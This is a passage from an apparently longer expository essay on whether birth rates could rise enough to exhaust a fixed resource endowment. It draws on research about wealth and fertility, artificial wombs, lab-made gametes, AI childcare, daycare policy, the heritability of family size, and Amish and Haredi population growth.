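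People's answers about the ideal family may have little to do with their own plans. In *The Gap Between Lifetime Fertility Intentions and Completed Fertility in Europe and the United States*, Beaujouan and Berghammer (2019) therefore compared how many children women in their early twenties intended to have with how many women of the same generation had had by their forties. In all 20 countries, the women had fewer children than intended, and more remained childless than had expected to. In most countries the gap was widest among highly educated women, who tend to have the most to lose from interrupting a career.

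In a survey of 14 countries for the United Nations Population Fund's report *The Real Fertility Crisis* (2025), about four in ten respondents named financial limits as a reason for having fewer children than they wanted, and about one in five named job insecurity. Fewer named the lack of a suitable partner, which is harder to solve with money. These answers may overstate the importance of cost, because "we couldn't afford it" is easier to tell an interviewer than "we preferred our life as it was". The lottery studies suggest some overstatement, since most people who could suddenly afford a child still did not have one.

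Closing the gap entirely would not by itself produce rapid growth. Families of 2.2 children would increase the population by about 0.15% a year. Families of 2.7 would increase it by more than 0.8%, enough to fill the worked example's endowment in roughly 2,400 years. Growth well above 1% would require people to want more children than they now say they do. That could happen, since many Americans in the 1960s considered four children ideal. People tend to want families like those around them, and a society where three children were common might come to see four as normal.

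### From a windfall to a world without work

Tsai and colleagues find an elasticity (the percentage change in births for each 1% change in wealth) of 0.04 to 0.05, and they cite 0.13 from Lovenheim and Mumford's study of housing wealth. If these figures held even for the hundredfold and thousandfold increases in wealth that Shulman imagines, a population that starts with 1.5 children per woman would reach the following rates.

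| Elasticity | 100 times as rich | 1,000 times as rich |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.05 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| 0.13 | 2.7 | 3.7 |

With the Taiwanese figures, even a thousandfold increase in wealth barely brings fertility back to replacement. The housing figure would produce population growth of nearly 2% a year. So the small-share argument depends on how strongly wealth affects fertility. Researchers have measured that effect only for much smaller changes in wealth, and the plausible values imply fertility both above and below replacement.

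Past growth is a reason to distrust any such extrapolation. Average world income has more than doubled since the 1960s, and at any of these elasticities fertility should have risen a little. It fell by more than half, because the rising value of people's time, changing norms and the other causes of the demographic transition outweighed any effect of the extra money. A lottery win leaves nearly all of these causes unchanged. The winner's friends still have jobs and small families, housing costs what it did before, and the children will one day need careers. Most winners also keep working, and Swedish winners reduced their work only modestly. Lottery studies therefore measure the effect of having more money, but provide very little evidence about the effect of having no job to return to.

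That missing effect could be large. If births have fallen mainly because parents' time became more valuable, full automation would remove the main cause of small families, and lottery results would greatly understate how much births would rise. If they have fallen mainly because of norms and the appeal of other activities, people might spend almost all their free time on those activities. The second explanation has somewhat more support. Fertility has fallen below replacement in countries as different as Thailand, Iran and Mexico, many of them far from rich, even though wages and women's employment vary widely among them. Free time and money would probably raise births somewhat, perhaps to around replacement, but no evidence so far suggests a rise to the three or more children per woman that would threaten a large endowment within two thousand years.

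This estimate is an average and assumes that people pay for their children out of their own share. A small group with a lasting preference for large families could differ greatly from the average, particularly if children inherit that preference. A per-head dividend would also change the incentives. If the $40,000 a year that Bostrom and colleagues imagine were paid to every child from birth, a family would receive $720,000 for each child by age 18, compared with the C$8,000 that produced Quebec's 25% increase.

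## Would artificial wombs and AI childcare raise birth rates?

Having a child takes more than money. It also requires a partner or a donor, the ability to conceive, nine months of pregnancy, years of care, and the willingness to be a parent for life. Lottery winners still have to supply most of these themselves. If machines could supply them, birth rates might rise more than the lottery studies suggest.

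### What a child costs in the United States

The US Department of Agriculture estimated that a middle-income married couple would spend $233,610 raising a child born in 2015 up to age 17. Housing made up 29% of this, food 18%, and childcare and education 16%. The estimate leaves out pregnancy, university and the parents' time.

The time parents spend raising a child may be worth more than the money they spend. In the American Time Use Survey for 2019, adults living with a child under six spent about 2.1 hours a day on direct care such as feeding, dressing and reading aloud. When the youngest child was 6 to 17, they spent about 50 minutes. A couple who matched these averages for 18 years would spend about 16,500 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work. At $20 an hour, that comes to $330,000. Siblings share some of these hours, but the total excludes time when parents keep an eye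 on a child while doing something else. Many mothers also lose pay. Kleven and colleagues (2019) found in *Child Penalties across Countries* that American women's earnings fall by 31% relative to men's in the long run after a first child.

| Part of the cost | What could reduce it | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a partner | Donated or laboratory-made eggs and sperm | The wish to raise a child with someone |
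| Fertility limits | IVF, laboratory-made eggs and sperm | Little, if the methods worked at any age |
| Pregnancy and birth | Surrogacy, a full artificial womb | Little, with a full artificial womb |
| Money | Cheap automated production, transfers | Competition for scarce goods such as good locations |
| Hours of care | Robot carers | The hours that parents want to spend |
| Attention | AI tutors and companions, in part | The child's need for the parents themselves |
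| Lasting commitment | Nothing obvious | Nearly all of it |

### How a partial artificial womb works

An artificial womb is a device that carries a fetus outside the body for part or all of gestation. Existing prototypes cover only part of gestation, and their makers intend them for babies born extremely early. A fetus gets its oxygen through the umbilical cord while its lungs are full of fluid. A baby born at 23 weeks has to breathe with lungs that are not ready, and the ventilator that keeps it alive can damage them. The device lets the baby go on living as a fetus for a few more weeks.

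Partridge, Davey and colleagues (2017) built the best-known artificial womb at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia and described it in *An extra-uterine system to physiologically support the extreme premature lamb*. They sealed each fetal lamb in a plastic bag, the "Biobag", and kept fresh, warm, sterile salt solution flowing through it. Tubes connected the umbilical blood vessels to an oxygenator, which added oxygen and removed carbon dioxide. The team relied on the lamb's heart to circulate the blood because pumps had overloaded the heart in earlier experiments. Sugar and amino acids went directly into the blood.

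Eight lambs lived in the final version of the device. Five entered it at 105 to 108 days of a 145-day gestation, when their lungs were about as developed as those of a human fetus at 23 or 24 weeks, and stayed for 25 to 28 days. The other three were older and stayed for 20 to 28 days. The lambs opened their eyes, grew wool and gained weight at a normal rate, and the researchers found no damage in the brains they examined. The researchers stopped at 28 days because their animal-research protocol required it.

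Lambs are an imperfect guide to human babies. At this stage they weigh a kilogram or more, roughly twice as much as a baby born at 23 weeks. When the Philadelphia team tried younger lambs the size of these babies, too much blood flowed through the circuit, fluid built up in the lambs' bodies, and the runs lasted only five to eight days. The part of the brain most likely to bleed in premature babies also matures much earlier in sheep, so the experiments could not measure that risk. Peers de Nieuwburgh, Dave and colleagues (2024), in *Assessment of extremely premature lambs supported by the Extrauterine Environment*, therefore used lambs at 90 to 95 days of gestation, whose brains are a closer match. Abdulraheem (2026), in *Artificial Placenta and Partial Ectogenesis for Extremely Preterm Infants*, points out that a placenta makes hormones and regulates nutrients as well as exchanging gases,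 and cites a sheep experiment in which fetuses survived for up to two weeks but grew less than they should have.

### How close are human trials?

In the United States, a human trial of an artificial womb needs an exemption from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). According to MIT Technology Review's *everything you need to know about artificial wombs* (2023), the agency would have to be convinced that babies were likely to benefit and would do at least as well as with current care. Its outside advisers discussed the matter in September 2023. Two years later the Philadelphia group still had no approval, according to *Location, location, location*, a 2025 paper on how health professionals regard a fetus in such a device. Vitara Biomedical, the company that licensed the technology, has raised more than $125 million, Medical Brief reports, but discloses little about its progress.

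A group in Barcelona has kept a sheep fetus alive for 21 days, and one of its sheep, Gaia, was developing normally at 13 months, according to El Periódico's *La investigación fetal avanza en Barcelona* (2026). The group plans a first human trial for late 2028 or early 2029 and is seeking €8 million for the clinical phase (El Español, *La incubadora líquida que reproduce las funciones del útero materno*, 2026). Matt Kemp, who leads an Australian project, told reporters that clinical use was at least 10 to 15 years away (Xinhua, *Researchers working on artificial placentas for premature babies*, 2026). A first trial can come many years before routine use, so the two forecasts are closer than they look. But Bashier, Balhamar and colleagues reviewed 22 animal studies in *Artificial Womb Technology* (2026) and thought it unclear what evidence supports moving to human trials.

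Even if artificial wombs saved every baby born between weeks 22 and 26, birth rates would hardly change. By El Español's figures, 500 to 600 babies a year are born that early in Spain, less than 0.2% of Spanish births, and some of them already survive. The Philadelphia team wrote that it aimed to improve outcomes for babies hospitals already treat, not to move the limit of viability earlier.

### Gestation from start to finish

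Birth rates could change much more if a device replaced pregnancy entirely, which nobody has achieved in humans. Laboratories have kept human embryos alive for about two weeks after fertilization, when many countries require them to stop. The partial devices take over at about 22 weeks of pregnancy, which is about 20 weeks after fertilization. In the roughly 18 weeks between, an embryo has to form a working placenta and all of its organs.

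Aguilera-Castrejon and colleagues (2021), in *Ex Utero Mouse Embryogenesis from Pre-gastrulation to Late Organogenesis*, grew mouse embryos in rotating bottles until day 11 of a gestation of about 20 days. After that, the embryos were too big to absorb enough oxygen from the surrounding liquid. Geo News' *Scientists hatch live chicks in artificial egg* (2026) reports that Colossal Biosciences hatched live chicks from an artificial egg and called the device a stepping stone towards an artificial womb. But birds develop outside the mother and need no placenta, so the chicks are weak evidence about mammals. The Swaddle's *Artificial Wombs to Enhanced Babies, How Ethical is the Future of Birth?* explains that EctoLife, a supposed factory for 30,000 babies a year, was only a concept video.

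A few people can already have a child without being pregnant, by paying a surrogate. In the United States this often costs well over $100,000. Many rich families could afford that, but few use surrogacy to have more children. Legal risk and unease about hiring another woman's body probably deter some of them, and an artificial womb would remove at least the second objection. Still, pregnancy does not seem to be the main reason rich families stay small. The number of women who physically need a substitute womb is also low. SAN's *Uterus transplants are becoming more successful* (2026) puts infertility caused by a missing or non-working uterus at about one woman in 500.

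### Eggs and sperm made from other cells

Age limits far more people's ability to have children than the lack of a uterus does, mainly because eggs become scarcer and accumulate chromosome errors. In vitro gametogenesis, which makes eggs or sperm from other cells in a laboratory, could remove that limit. It could also let two men, two women or a person with no working eggs or sperm have a genetically related child.

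Making eggs from skin cells works in mice, though inefficiently. In *Generation of Functional Oocytes from Male Mice in Vitro*, Murakami and colleagues (2023) turned skin cells from male mice into stem cells and then into eggs. They transferred 630 of the resulting embryos to female mice, and seven pups were born.

Human work is at a much earlier stage. Marti Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *Induction of Experimental Cell Division to Generate Cells with Reduced Chromosome Ploidy*, replaced the nuclei of donated eggs with nuclei from human skin cells. A skin cell has twice as many chromosomes as an egg should have, so they induced each egg to discard half. Of the 82 eggs they then fertilized, about 9% developed for six days, to the stage at which clinics transfer embryos, but the embryos had the wrong combinations of chromosomes. The method also uses one donated egg for every egg it makes,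 so it would not increase the supply. Stem cells could provide almost unlimited numbers of eggs, but nobody has yet completed that process with human cells and shown that the result is safe.

### What a robot nanny could do

Once a child is born, the largest remaining burden is the time that care takes. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman responded to the view that no one would want a robot nanny. He imagines one that is available day and night, never loses patience, and knows the child well. It could tutor the child individually, treat medical emergencies, and draw on experience with millions of other children. Human nannies have to sleep, so round-the-clock care requires several of them, and the child has to get used to each one. Parents could also set how strongly the child bonds with the machine rather than with them.

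Tutoring is the part of AI childcare with the best evidence. *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning* (Kestin et al., 2025) found that Harvard physics students learned more than twice as much with a carefully designed AI tutor as in a good class, and in less time. But results depend on the design. In *Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025), Turkish high-school students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot solved more problems while they had it, but scored 17% lower than other students in an exam without it.

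Those students were teenagers and adults. Products for small children have a poorer record. The consumer group US PIRG Education Fund tested AI toys for its report *Trouble in Toyland 2025* and found that a talking teddy bear would explain where to find knives and matches and discuss sex in detail. The maker suspended sales. Better engineering can presumably fix faults like these, but no tutor or toy can lift, feed or bathe a baby, and nobody has tested a machine as an infant's main carer.

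Research on human carers suggests what might go wrong with AI childcare. The American NICHD Study of Early Child Care (1997) followed more than 1,100 infants and found that time in daycare did not by itself make them less securely attached to their mothers. The risk of insecure attachment rose when infants had both poor or extensive daycare and a mother who responded insensitively at home. The kibbutzim, Israel's collective communities, provide a stronger test because some used to have children sleep in a communal house supervised by watchwomen. *Sleeping Out of Home in a Kibbutz Communal Arrangement* (Sagi et al., 1994) classed 48% of these infants as securely attached to their mothers, compared with 80% of kibbutz infants who slept at home. A robot that came as soon as a child woke might avoid this problem, or the child might become attached to the robot. Parents who objected to that would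 want to do much of the care themselves.

### What happened when care became cheaper

Public daycare takes over part of the same work, and several countries have expanded it faster in some places than in others, so researchers can estimate its effect on birth rates by comparing those places. *Children of a (Policy) Revolution* (Bauernschuster, Hener and Rainer, 2016) found that an increase of ten percentage points in the share of small children with a public daycare place raised birth rates in western German counties by 2.8%. *Child-Care Availability and Fertility in Norway* (Rindfuss and colleagues, 2010) estimated that increasing the share of preschool children with a daycare place from zero to 60% led the average woman to have 0.5 to 0.7 more children.

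Extrapolated from no daycare coverage to full coverage, the German result implies that fertility would rise from 1.5 children per woman to about 1.9, and the Norwegian result implies a rise to between 2.3 and 2.7. Most rich countries already have much of this coverage, so they have less to gain. On the other hand, daycare helps only during working hours, while AI childcare could also cover nights, weekends and sick days.

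The cost of raising children also seems to affect birth rates. Mörk, Sjögren and Svaleryd (2013) report in *Childcare Costs and the Demand for Children* that when Sweden capped daycare fees in 2002, couples had more first children and more third or later ones, while second children mostly came sooner. Kibbutzim had shared the whole cost of raising children among all members until a financial crisis led many of them to charge parents. Ebenstein, Hazan and Simhon (2016) estimated in *Changing the Cost of Children and Fertility* that this change reduced lifetime fertility by 0.65 children. The effect is large, but kibbutz members are an unusual group.

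### What happened when conception became easier

Access to IVF has had much less effect. By the early 2000s, fifteen American states had required insurers to cover infertility treatment or offer coverage for it. *Effects of Infertility Insurance Mandates on Fertility* (Schmidt 2007) found that first births rose among women over 35. But *Coverage of Infertility Treatment and Fertility Outcomes* (Machado and Sanz-de-Galdeano 2015) found no increase in the number of children women had by the end of their fertile years. Women had their first child later, which suggests that some waited because they were relying on treatment. *Can Assisted Reproductive Technologies Help to Offset Population Ageing?* (Hoorens et al. 2007) estimated that British fertility would rise by only about 0.04 children per woman if Britain used these treatments as much as Denmark.

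IVF is a limited test of what laboratory-made eggs could do, because it often fails at the ages when people most need it. Leridon (2004), in *Can Assisted Reproduction Technology Compensate for the Natural Decline in Fertility with Age?*, calculated that it makes up for only half of the births lost when women postpone trying to conceive from age 30 to 35, and less than 30% when they postpone from 35 to 40. A method that worked as well at 50 as at younger ages would recover nearly all of these lost births, but it would also remove the deadline, so people might keep postponing.

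### Suppressed demand, or a limited wish for children?

The case for a large rise is that each of these reforms removed only a small part of the burden. Free daycare doesn't help with pregnancy, nights or school holidays, and IVF doesn't make raising a child easier. If people have fewer children than they want because several burdens add up, removing one might raise birth rates only modestly, while removing all of them might raise birth rates a lot. Americans who can afford the most help seem to use it. Hazan and Zoabi (2015), in *Do Highly Educated Women Choose Smaller Families?*, found that women with advanced degrees had more children than women with only a college degree, and they attribute this to paid help with childcare and housework.

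The opposing argument is that people who don't have another child mostly don't want one. In a Pew Research Center survey (2024) of childless Americans under 50 who did not expect to have children, 57% said a major reason was that they just didn't want to, while 36% named the cost and 13% a medical problem. The closest a whole city has come to trying robot nannies is Hong Kong, where roughly a third of families with children employ a live-in domestic worker, yet women have about 0.8 children each. This help removes only some of the obstacles to having children, since flats there are tiny and competition between schools is fierce.

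The history of household appliances also gives reason to doubt that artificial wombs and AI childcare would raise birth rates much. Bailey and Collins (2011), in *Did Improvements in Household Technology Cause the Baby Boom?*, found that births in the 1940s and 1950s had not risen more where appliances spread faster, and that the Amish, who used few of them, had a baby boom too. Some economists had credited the boom to washing machines and refrigerators. Parents may also spend the hours they save on the children they already have. Ramey and Ramey (2010), in *The Rug Rat Race*, found that American parents, especially college graduates, began to spend much more time on childcare in the 1990s, although they were richer than before and could have bought more help.

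Nothing here suggests that people would average far more than the two to three children that Europeans and Americans already call ideal. Automated care would probably bring families closer to that ideal. It could also change the ideal, since people who call two children ideal have in mind the work that raising children takes now.

### A few very large families

Cheap care changes what is possible for the largest families far more than for typical ones, so the average could be misleading. A mother can carry only one pregnancy at a time, and nobody can personally bring up 50 children, since four hours a day split among them would leave less than five minutes for each. But time would not limit a parent who was content to leave the rest of the care to machines, and with full artificial wombs, neither would pregnancy.

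A few rich men have already had very large families by hiring people to do much of what artificial wombs and AI childcare would do. In 2018 a Bangkok court gave Mitsutoki Shigeta, a Japanese businessman, sole custody of 13 children he had fathered through surrogates. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 on Xu Bo, a Chinese video-game billionaire whose company claims he has more than 100 children, many of them born to surrogates in the United States.

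A few such people would be enough to change the total. Suppose 99 of every 100 women have 1.8 children on average, which by itself would slowly shrink the population, and the other woman has 50. The overall average is then 2.3, which is above replacement, and her children make up more than a fifth of the next generation. If she has 100, the average is 2.8 and the population grows by about 0.9% a year. With a dividend of $40,000 per person, her household would also receive $4 million a year.

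There is little sign that one person in a hundred wants this. In Gallup's 2023 survey, about 2% of Americans named six or more children as ideal, and six is far below 50. But far fewer people would be enough if their children also had families this large. Shulman puts the maximum growth of a population through ordinary reproduction at about 4% a year, because pregnancy and growing up take so long. Artificial wombs would not shorten childhood, but if every woman had 100 children at around the age of 30, the population would grow by almost 14% a year. If a single couple's descendants all kept this up, they would be using the worked example's entire endowment, a ten-thousandth of the Sun's output, after about 330 years.

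## Would selection bring high fertility back?

A few very large families would threaten a fixed endowment only if their children also had large families. Family size runs in families, through both genes and upbringing, and people from large families make up a larger share of their generation than their parents did of theirs. Some researchers therefore expect low fertility to rise again on its own, because future generations will descend from the people who keep having children despite contraception, careers and entertainment.

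### The breeder's equation

Breeders of plants and animals use a short formula to predict how quickly a trait will change when some individuals leave more offspring than others:

R = h² × S.

R is the response, the change in the trait's average from one generation to the next. S is the selection differential, the gap between the average of the whole population and the average of those who become parents, counting each parent once per child. The heritability, h², is the share of the variation that comes from inherited differences. If family size were entirely luck, h² would be zero, and people from large families would on average have no more children than anyone else.

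Suppose of ten women, two have no children, two have one, three have two, two have three and one has four. Together they have 18 children, or 1.8 each. But the average child comes from a family of 2.67 children, because large families contribute more children and childless women contribute none. S is the difference, 0.87. With a heritability of 0.3, R is 0.3 × 0.87, or 0.26, so the next generation would have about 2.06 children per woman if nothing else changed.

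Most estimates of heritability come from twins. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins about half, so if identical twins have more similar numbers of children, genes probably explain part of the similarity. *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (Collins and Page, 2018) summarizes research on Danish twins. In that research, genes explained almost none of the variation in women's family size before the demographic transition, but as much as 40% or 50% during it. Estimates for modern populations mostly lie between 20% and 40%.

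The increase makes sense because selection had long ago removed most genes that led to small families under the old conditions, and contraception and new ways of life then made different traits important. Robert VerBruggen suggests in the Institute for Family Studies' *Will Evolution Undo the Demographic Transition?* that a high sex drive was once enough to produce children, while today it helps to want them and to want more after the first two. People probably always differed in how much they wanted children, but this used to have little effect on how many they had.

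Collins and Page also cite a Danish study of people born in 1968 and 1969. The 8.8% who had at least four siblings accounted for 15.1% of all children born to the cohort by the end of 1994. This figure probably exaggerates the final difference, since the cohort was then only about 26 and people from large families may have started having children earlier.

### A projection with inherited fertility

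In its national population projections, the United Nations assumes that fertility will settle around a long-term average after the demographic transition. Collins and Page kept the rest of the UN's method but replaced this assumption with the breeder's equation. They set heritability at 0.3 and divided each generation into six five-year steps. They also assumed that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, which makes the selection differential (S) one child at any level of fertility. Selection therefore adds 0.05 children per woman every five years, or 0.3 per generation.

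| Region | Fertility in 2095–2100 without inheritance | With inheritance | Population in 2100 without inheritance | With inheritance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 1.82 | 2.21 | 11.3 billion | 12.4 billion |
| Europe | 1.83 | 2.46 | 660 million | 800 million |
| North America | 1.85 | 2.67 | 500 million | 650 million |

If fertility is inherited, the chance that world population stops growing this century falls below 5%. The effect in Africa is small because most African countries have not yet completed the demographic transition.

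An extra billion people would use only a small share of a ten-thousandth of the Sun's output, but the model has no upper limit. If fertility started at replacement and rose by 0.3 children every generation, people would use up the worked example's endowment in about 675 years, when women would average nearly nine children. That is very unlikely, because selection uses up the variation it works on. A rise that stopped at three children per woman is more plausible, and the endowment would then last about 1,700 years.

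Fertility has so far been lower than predicted. In *Evolution, Fertility and the Ageing Population* (2012), Collins and Richards proposed that a recent upturn in rich countries' fertility was the start of a broad rise to above-replacement levels. American fertility has since fallen from about 1.9 to about 1.6. The UN's 2017 projections, which Collins and Page used as their starting point, put world fertility at about 2.4 in the late 2020s, but it is already about 2.2. Selection may still have been raising fertility during these years, but if so, other factors lowered it by more.

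### Falling fertility in high-fertility groups

In *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022) accept that people from large families tend to have large families themselves, but deny that this must lead to population growth. To see whether high-fertility groups stay that way, they used surveys from 48 mostly developing countries, which account for about 60% of the world's births. The number of children women had by age 30 fell between those born in the early 1950s and those born in the late 1980s in all but two countries. It also fell in each of 16 groups of Indian women, divided by region, religion, education and whether they lived in a city.

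Religious Americans have more children than other Americans, but completed family size fell by about 20% in both groups between women born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s. Religious groups also lose members, and the share of Americans who described themselves as religious fell from 57% in 1988 to 43% in 2019.

Arenberg and colleagues put these losses into a Markov model, in which a person's type depends only on the parent's type and on fixed probabilities. Women are either high-fertility, with F daughters each, or low-fertility, with too few daughters to replace themselves. A daughter of a high-fertility mother is also high-fertility with probability p. If no daughters of low-fertility mothers become high-fertility, the number of high-fertility women is multiplied by p × F each generation. When p × F is below one, the high-fertility group shrinks even if F is above one, and eventually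 the whole population shrinks too.

The population can shrink even when some daughters of low-fertility mothers become high-fertility themselves. In Arenberg and colleagues' example, high-fertility women have 1.2 daughters and low-fertility women have 0.33. A high-fertility mother's daughter has an 80% chance of being high-fertility too, and a low-fertility mother's daughter has a 75% chance of being low-fertility too. This population shrinks even though a survey of it would find a strong correlation between mothers' and daughters' family sizes. However, the decline is only about 1.3% per generation, and raising the 80% to 82% turns it into growth.

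### The assumption that divides the two papers

Both papers assume that fertility passes imperfectly from parents to children. With a heritability of 0.3, children's own families exceed the norm by, on average, only 30% as much as their parents' family did. The papers differ on the level that fertility falls back to. In Collins and Page's model, children's fertility falls back towards their country's current average, which already includes the effect of earlier selection, so the average keeps rising. In Arenberg and colleagues' model, the fertility of children who don't take after a high-fertility mother drops to a fixed level far below replacement.

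This disagreement is about culture. Collins and Page assume that no new technology or way of life will push births down further in countries that have completed the transition. They admit that this could be wrong, and say that robotics, artificial intelligence and very attractive virtual reality might raise or lower fertility. Arenberg and colleagues allow that desired family size could keep falling in every group, including the groups that now want the most children.

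The past half-century supports Arenberg and colleagues. As they point out, Collins and Page's model implies that fertility in such countries always rises, but it has mostly fallen. Hanson makes a similar objection in *How Long Will Population Fall?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He sees no sign of selection in the long declines of ancient Greece and Rome or in the last few centuries of falling births, and finds it suspicious that selection would become strong enough to reverse the decline just now.

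The delay may have occurred because selection was weak during much of the fertility decline. In *Intergenerational Associations and the Fertility Transition*, Vogl found in data from 40 developing countries that the link between parents' and children's family sizes breaks down when fertility begins to fall and strengthens again later. Page, replying below Hanson's post, accepted that it was fair to ask whether fertility would rise above replacement again, but added that anyone who expects culture to keep it low has to explain how culture can offset an effect that accumulates.

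One possible explanation is that new reasons to have fewer children keep appearing. In a model by Kolk and colleagues, which both papers discuss, people inherit a preference about family size from their parents and pick up lifestyles from others. A new low-fertility lifestyle spreads quickly among those it suits, and then the people who resisted it gradually outbreed those who adopted it. But fertility can stay low if new lifestyles of this kind keep appearing, because each one attracts some people who resisted the last.

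### The Amish and the Haredim

Groups can also pass on high fertility through upbringing, without any genetic difference. The two best-documented cases in rich countries are the Amish (Christian communities in North America that restrict technology and contact with outsiders) and Israel's Haredim (ultra-Orthodox Jews).

For such groups, retention, the share of children who stay as adults, matters as much as births. If women have six children and 85% of them stay, each generation is 6 × 0.85 / 2 = 2.55 times as large as the last, ignoring early deaths. With 30 years between generations, the group grows about 3.1% a year. Growth stops only if retention falls to one third.

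The Amish are close to this example. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) puts their number at 421,200, up from 318,390 in 2017, which is also about 3.1% growth a year. The college reports five or more children per family and retention of at least 85%. Steven Nolt, who directs the college's Amish research centre, told the radio station WYSO (2024) that families have six to seven children and retention is nearly 90%. Both sources say that the Amish double about every 20 years, but doubling would take 22 years at 3.1% growth and 28 years at the last year's rate of 2.5%.

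The Haredi population is larger and growing slightly faster. Regev and Miletzky (2026), in *State of Haredi Society Annual Report 2025*, put it at 1.31 million in Israel, about 13% of the country's population. It grows by 3.85% a year from births minus deaths, or 3.45% after accounting for people who leave or join. Women have 6.2 children on average, the lowest figure in 40 years. Cahaner and Malach (2025), in *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel 2025*, count 1.45 million and put growth at 4.2%, but also find that fertility has fallen from 7.5 children per woman to 6.5 in about two decades.

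Small differences in these assumptions matter after a few decades. Regev and Miletzky expect the Haredim to make up about 23% of Israelis in 2065 if fertility stays at 6.2 children per woman, and 18% if it averages five. The Israel Democracy Institute expects almost one in four Israelis to be Haredi by 2050, according to Tercatin's *By 2050, almost one in four Israelis will be ultra-Orthodox, study indicates*.

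Haredi streams also differ widely in retention. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Transitions Between Religious Groups among Israeli Jews* estimated how many people raised in each stream had left Haredi life by 2017. The table combines these estimates with Regev and Miletzky's fertility figures.

| Stream | Children per woman | Share who leave | Size of next generation relative to the last |
|---|---|---|---|
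| Hasidic | 7.0 | 5.4% | 3.3 |
| Litvak (Lithuanian) | 6.6 | 8.6% | 3.0 |
| Sephardic | 5.3 | 26.4% | 2.0 |

The Hasidim have the most children of any Haredi stream and also keep the largest share of them. If these rates continued, the Hasidic share of the Haredim would grow, so Haredi fertility and retention would rise even if no family changed its behaviour. Part of the Sephardic figure reflects families who joined recently and whose children often leave, but about 20% of children leave even from long-established Sephardic families.

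Estimates of how many people leave the Haredi community are uncertain. Ynetnews' *Switching sides* reports a Pew survey in which more than 90% of people raised Haredi were still Haredi, compared with the institute's overall figure of 87%. But Pew interviewed only 591 Israeli Jews, and few of them can have been raised Haredi, so the institute's much larger dataset is better evidence.

### Hanson's case for insular groups

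In Overcoming Bias' *The Insular Fertile Future*, Hanson argues that a worldwide elite culture, which honours careers more than parenthood, spreads low fertility wherever it reaches. He therefore predicts that the groups that eventually reverse the decline will be both highly fertile and insular, using some mixture of genes, culture and technology to stop their young people from joining the majority. He thinks insularity is the harder part. As he writes in Overcoming Bias' *Bow To Our Future Overlords*, whole nations with distinct cultures have failed to resist the low-fertility norm, and only a few groups, such as the Amish, have been closed enough to do so.

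At constant growth rates, such a group could become the majority quickly by historical standards. Suppose a group makes up 0.1% of humanity and grows by 3.5% a year while everyone else shrinks by 0.7%. Its size relative to everyone else then grows by about 4.2% a year, and the two are equal in number after ln(999) / 0.042, or about 164 years. Starting from today's population, each would then have about 2.6 billion people. The Amish and Israel's Haredim together make up only about 0.02% of humanity, so they would take about 200 years at the same rates, or about 265 if they grew at the 2.5% a year of the latest Amish figures.

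A reader replied to Hanson that insular rural life does not scale, because the United States has no room for 300 million Amish in small farming communities. As land ran out, they would have to have fewer children or move to cities and mix with everyone else. The Haredim are a partial counterexample, since they maintain high fertility in crowded cities such as Jerusalem and Bnei Brak, though with heavy public support. But no group has kept up such growth for nearly as long as a large endowment would last. A group that started at 0.1% of humanity would need 39 doublings to use up the worked example's endowment. By Hanson's account, the Amish have doubled every two decades for over a century, which makes five or six doublings.

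### What abundance and media could do to retention

Haredi history suggests that retention depends on both money and isolation. About 13% of those born into Haredi families between 1957 and 1961 have left, and more left in earlier generations, according to The Times of Israel's *'Not an issue of faith, but rather of lifestyle'*. From the 1970s the community closed itself off and leaving became harder. The Israel Democracy Institute found the lowest rate of leaving among people born in that decade, who were in their twenties when state subsidies were generous. The government cut the subsidies sharply in 2003. Among people born between 1993 and 1997, the rate of leaving is ten times the rate of joining.

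An automated economy could restore those favourable conditions and improve on them. Regev and Miletzky attribute the recent fall in Haredi births partly to the cost of living and partly to women's entry into more demanding jobs. If every child received a dividend, neither would matter much. Families would also have less need to deal with outsiders as employers, colleagues or customers. AI tutors could teach mathematics in a form the community approved, and software could filter whatever else a child read or watched.

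The same money could make it easier to leave a closed community. People who leave may lose their family's support, and many have little of the schooling that employers expect. Someone with their own income and an AI tutor would have less to fear. The effect would depend heavily on who received the money. A dividend paid to parents would strengthen the parents' position, while young people could use a dividend they controlled themselves to leave.

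New media have probably weakened both retention and fertility. Cahaner and Malach report that the share of Haredi adults who use the internet rose from 28% in 2008 to 69%. Over the same period, fertility fell and young people became more likely to leave, though other changes in those years could also explain these trends. The American Spectator's *Amish Population Surpasses 400,000* describes a study of speakers of Pennsylvania Dutch, the language of most Amish. Those who lived on farms without phones showed no sign of limiting births even after 35, while speakers as a whole showed modest signs of doing so from about that age. Phones may not be the cause, since the strictest families are also the least likely to own them.

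Persuasive AI could encourage people to leave a high-fertility community or to stay. A system that knew a teenager's doubts could argue for leaving more effectively than any television programme, while a community could give each child an AI companion that argued for staying. The community has the advantage of reaching children first. Nobody has good evidence about which influence would be stronger, but retention would have to fall a long way to stop growth on its own. With six children per woman, it would have to fall from 85% to 33%. The threshold rises to 50% with four children and 67% with three, so outside influence is most likely to end a group's growth by reducing both family size and retention.

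### Does selection have enough time?

Genetic selection is slow compared with cultural change. In Collins and Page's model, it adds 0.3 children per woman in a generation. World fertility has fallen by an average of about 1.4 children per woman per generation since the 1960s, more than four times as fast. The growth of insular groups works faster than genetic selection but still takes about two centuries to change the world's population. Hanson makes an exception for the case where human-level AI or an end to ageing comes first. The small-share argument assumes that machines already do all the work, so it falls under that exception.

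New technology would not end selection, but it could change which people selection favours. Cheap robot parents are a reasonable expectation in a fully automated economy, though Hanson calls them a "faint hope" for ending the fertility decline. If artificial wombs and robot carers worked well, the Amish would probably refuse them, and the fastest-growing families might be secular ones that used them eagerly. If a couple's descendants all had 100 children per woman, they would outnumber the Amish within about 125 years.

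Such families would also be much less vulnerable to the losses that Arenberg and colleagues describe. A group with 100 children per woman has to keep only 2% of them to avoid shrinking. If one child in ten wanted a family that large, the group would grow fivefold each generation, or by more than 5% a year. Imperfect inheritance is a good reason to doubt that today's large families will dominate the future. It is a much weaker reason once machines can bear and raise the children, and it might not apply at all to minds that can copy themselves exactly.

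## How much would longer lives add to the population?

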